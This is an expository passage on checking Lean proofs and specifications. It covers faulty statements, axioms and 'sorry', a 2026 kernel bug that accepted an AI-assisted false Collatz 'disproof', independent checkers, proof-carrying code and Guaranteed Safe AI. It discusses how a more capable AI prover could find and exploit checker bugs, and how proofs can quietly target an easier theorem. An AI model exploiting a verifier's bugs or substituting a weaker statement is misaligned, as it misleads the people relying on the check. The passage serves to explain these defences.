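This is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, uses a similar example. Adding the conditions `(hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y)` would correct the statement. Someone would probably notice the mistake anyway, because a false statement has no valid proof.

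A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it has a valid proof. Suppose a bank wants a guarantee that an account never goes below zero, and somebody writes it as `0 ≤ balance - payment`. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement is therefore true for every payment, even one ten times the balance. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, but also that checking a statement takes far less work than checking a proof.

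How much a reader still has to check depends on the definitions behind the statement. The Riemann hypothesis leaves only a few lines to check, because experts had already checked the necessary definitions in Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system from the company Axiom proved in Lean, is much harder to state. According to Xena, the relevant definitions take up around 5,600 lines, most of them written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the definitions are right is Axiom's proof, since a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false.

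Sometimes the code proves a different theorem from the paper. OpenAI released hundreds of results in October 2026, and 290 of them came with Lean code. In around 38 of these (13 per cent), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily have thought that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

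A proof can also assume too much. Lean has three standard axioms: logically equivalent statements are equal, related objects become equal when grouped into classes, and one can choose an element from any nonempty type. An author can add others, and an axiom that contradicts the rest would make every statement provable. An author can also write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, which amounts to assuming the result. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any use of `sorry`.

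The manual recommends a tool called Comparator for proofs from untrusted sources, including AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed. A person writes the theorem statement in a separate file, and Comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. This prevents whoever submits the proof from substituting an easier theorem unnoticed.

### Errors in the kernel

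The kernel is a computer program and can have bugs. In July 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel let through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that de Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

The false proof had also passed an older version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson's blog Machine Logic, questions whether independent checkers are worth the trouble. Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. But when OpenAI used a specialised AI to search Lean's kernel for more mistakes, nanoda caught every one the AI found. This is reasonable evidence that a second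 checker helps, though two checkers written by people with similar habits may still share mistakes.

Lean now comes with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent, so it can't accept a proof of a contradiction. Claude wrote both the program and the consistency proof under close human supervision. The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent and that the compiler works, and the official kernel checked the consistency proof. Con-leche can check all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. People used it on the Riemann hypothesis proof within weeks of its release.

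If the kernel is correct, it doesn't matter how much more capable the author is than the checker. If the kernel has a bug, a more capable author is more likely to find it, as the Go attacker found KataGo's misjudgement of loops. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Unlike KataGo's network, a kernel is small enough for people to examine closely, and they can recheck old proofs after fixing it.

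### Programs that arrive with proofs

George Necula applied the same division of labour to software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). A computer often has to run code from a source it can't trust, such as a filter that picks out certain network packets. A run-time monitor would check the filter's memory accesses every time it ran. Necula instead had the supplier prove beforehand that all of them would be safe:

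1. The host computer's owner publishes a safety policy. For example, a filter may read only the packet it receives and write only to a small working area.
2. A program on the host goes through the supplied code and generates a logical formula. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy on every run.
3. The supplier provides a proof of the formula.
4. The host checks the proof once, then runs the code at full speed.

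Suppose a filter reads the byte at position i of an n-byte packet. The formula then includes the condition that i is at least 0 and less than n whenever the code reaches that instruction. If the code has just tested that i is in this range, the proof is short. If somebody tampers with the code in transit, the host will generate a different formula, and the old proof will fail unless the altered code also obeys the policy.

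The host does not need to know how the supplier wrote the code, so the supplier could be an AI system. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The success rate was 82 per cent in Dafny, which automates much of the proof; 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs; and 27 per cent in Lean.

Writing the specification as well is harder. *VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 189 programming tasks in Lean. In its original results, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4 per cent of the tasks and completed 3.6 per cent of the proofs. Its specifications were neither too weak nor too strict in 51.0 per cent of cases.

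The figures for proofs are certainly out of date, because AI systems have since written proofs with millions of lines. The figure for specifications may have improved too, but errors in specifications are harder to catch, because the kernel automatically rejects a faulty proof but can accept a proof of a faulty specification. For example, the theorem `never_overdraws` would also be true of a program that always paid nothing. To exclude that program, somebody has to think to add the requirement that requests within the balance be paid in full.

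The proof also covers only the code it is about. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a verified version of zlib, a widely used data compression program, by feeding it unusual inputs. This exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The error was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program depends on.

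### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it. People sometimes object that computer scientists have proved software verification to be impossible, and they usually have this theorem in mind.

The proof is similar to Alfonseca and colleagues' argument about safe programs. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program will ever overdraw an account. For any program P, we could build a new program that first runs P with payments switched off and then overdraws the account. The new program overdraws the account if and only if P stops. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

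The theorem leaves open whether a particular program can be proved safe. The proof for `pay` took one line. A proof checker avoids the problem because it doesn't have to decide whether every program is safe. It accepts programs that come with a valid proof and rejects all others, including some safe ones whose programmers couldn't find a proof. An engineer can also design a program so that a proof is easier to find, for instance by setting a maximum number of steps for every loop.

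### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend this approach to AI systems that act in the world. Their proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and which others can check.

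The filter on the car's brakes is a small example. Its world model is the physics of braking, its specification is that the car never hits the wall, and its proof shows that the car can still stop whenever the distance is at least v²/10. In a less predictable setting, the verifier could prove an upper limit on the probability of harm. The verifier could also check each plan the system proposes instead of the system itself, since nobody can yet verify a neural network as large as a language model.

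Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that a proof is about symbols, and that it guarantees something about the world only to the extent that the symbols describe the world correctly. Proving that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone, for example, would require a model of the human body far more detailed than any that exists. People's reactions to an AI system's words would be even harder to model.

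Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most ε if the world model is right, and the model has a probability δ of being wrong in a way that matters. The overall probability of harm is then at most ε + δ. If ε is one in a million and δ is 2 per cent, this limit is about 2 per cent, and lowering ε further would hardly change it. The verifier can't calculate δ, because it only checks whether the proof is valid given the model.

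Proponents reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete or exact. It can allow for a range of possibilities, as the braking calculation would by assuming the slipperiest road the car might meet. It can also cover only one area of use, and AI systems could help write it in a form that people can inspect. Engineers already rely on such models for bridges and aircraft. While the system is running, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler controller when the two differ.

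This reply works well when a wide margin still leaves the system useful and surprises appear early enough to act on. It is weaker for harm that develops slowly or that nobody measures. Sometimes a narrower specification can avoid the difficult science. For example, a proof could show that a DNA synthesiser makes only sequences on an approved list, which requires a model of the machine but not of the human body. Biologists would still have to decide which sequences belong on the list.

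A shop could prove in the same way that its payment software never refunds an order twice, since the software and its database have exact definitions. Whether a customer's parcel really went missing is harder to include. The world model would contain only the database entry recording the loss, so the proof would be just as valid if that entry were false.
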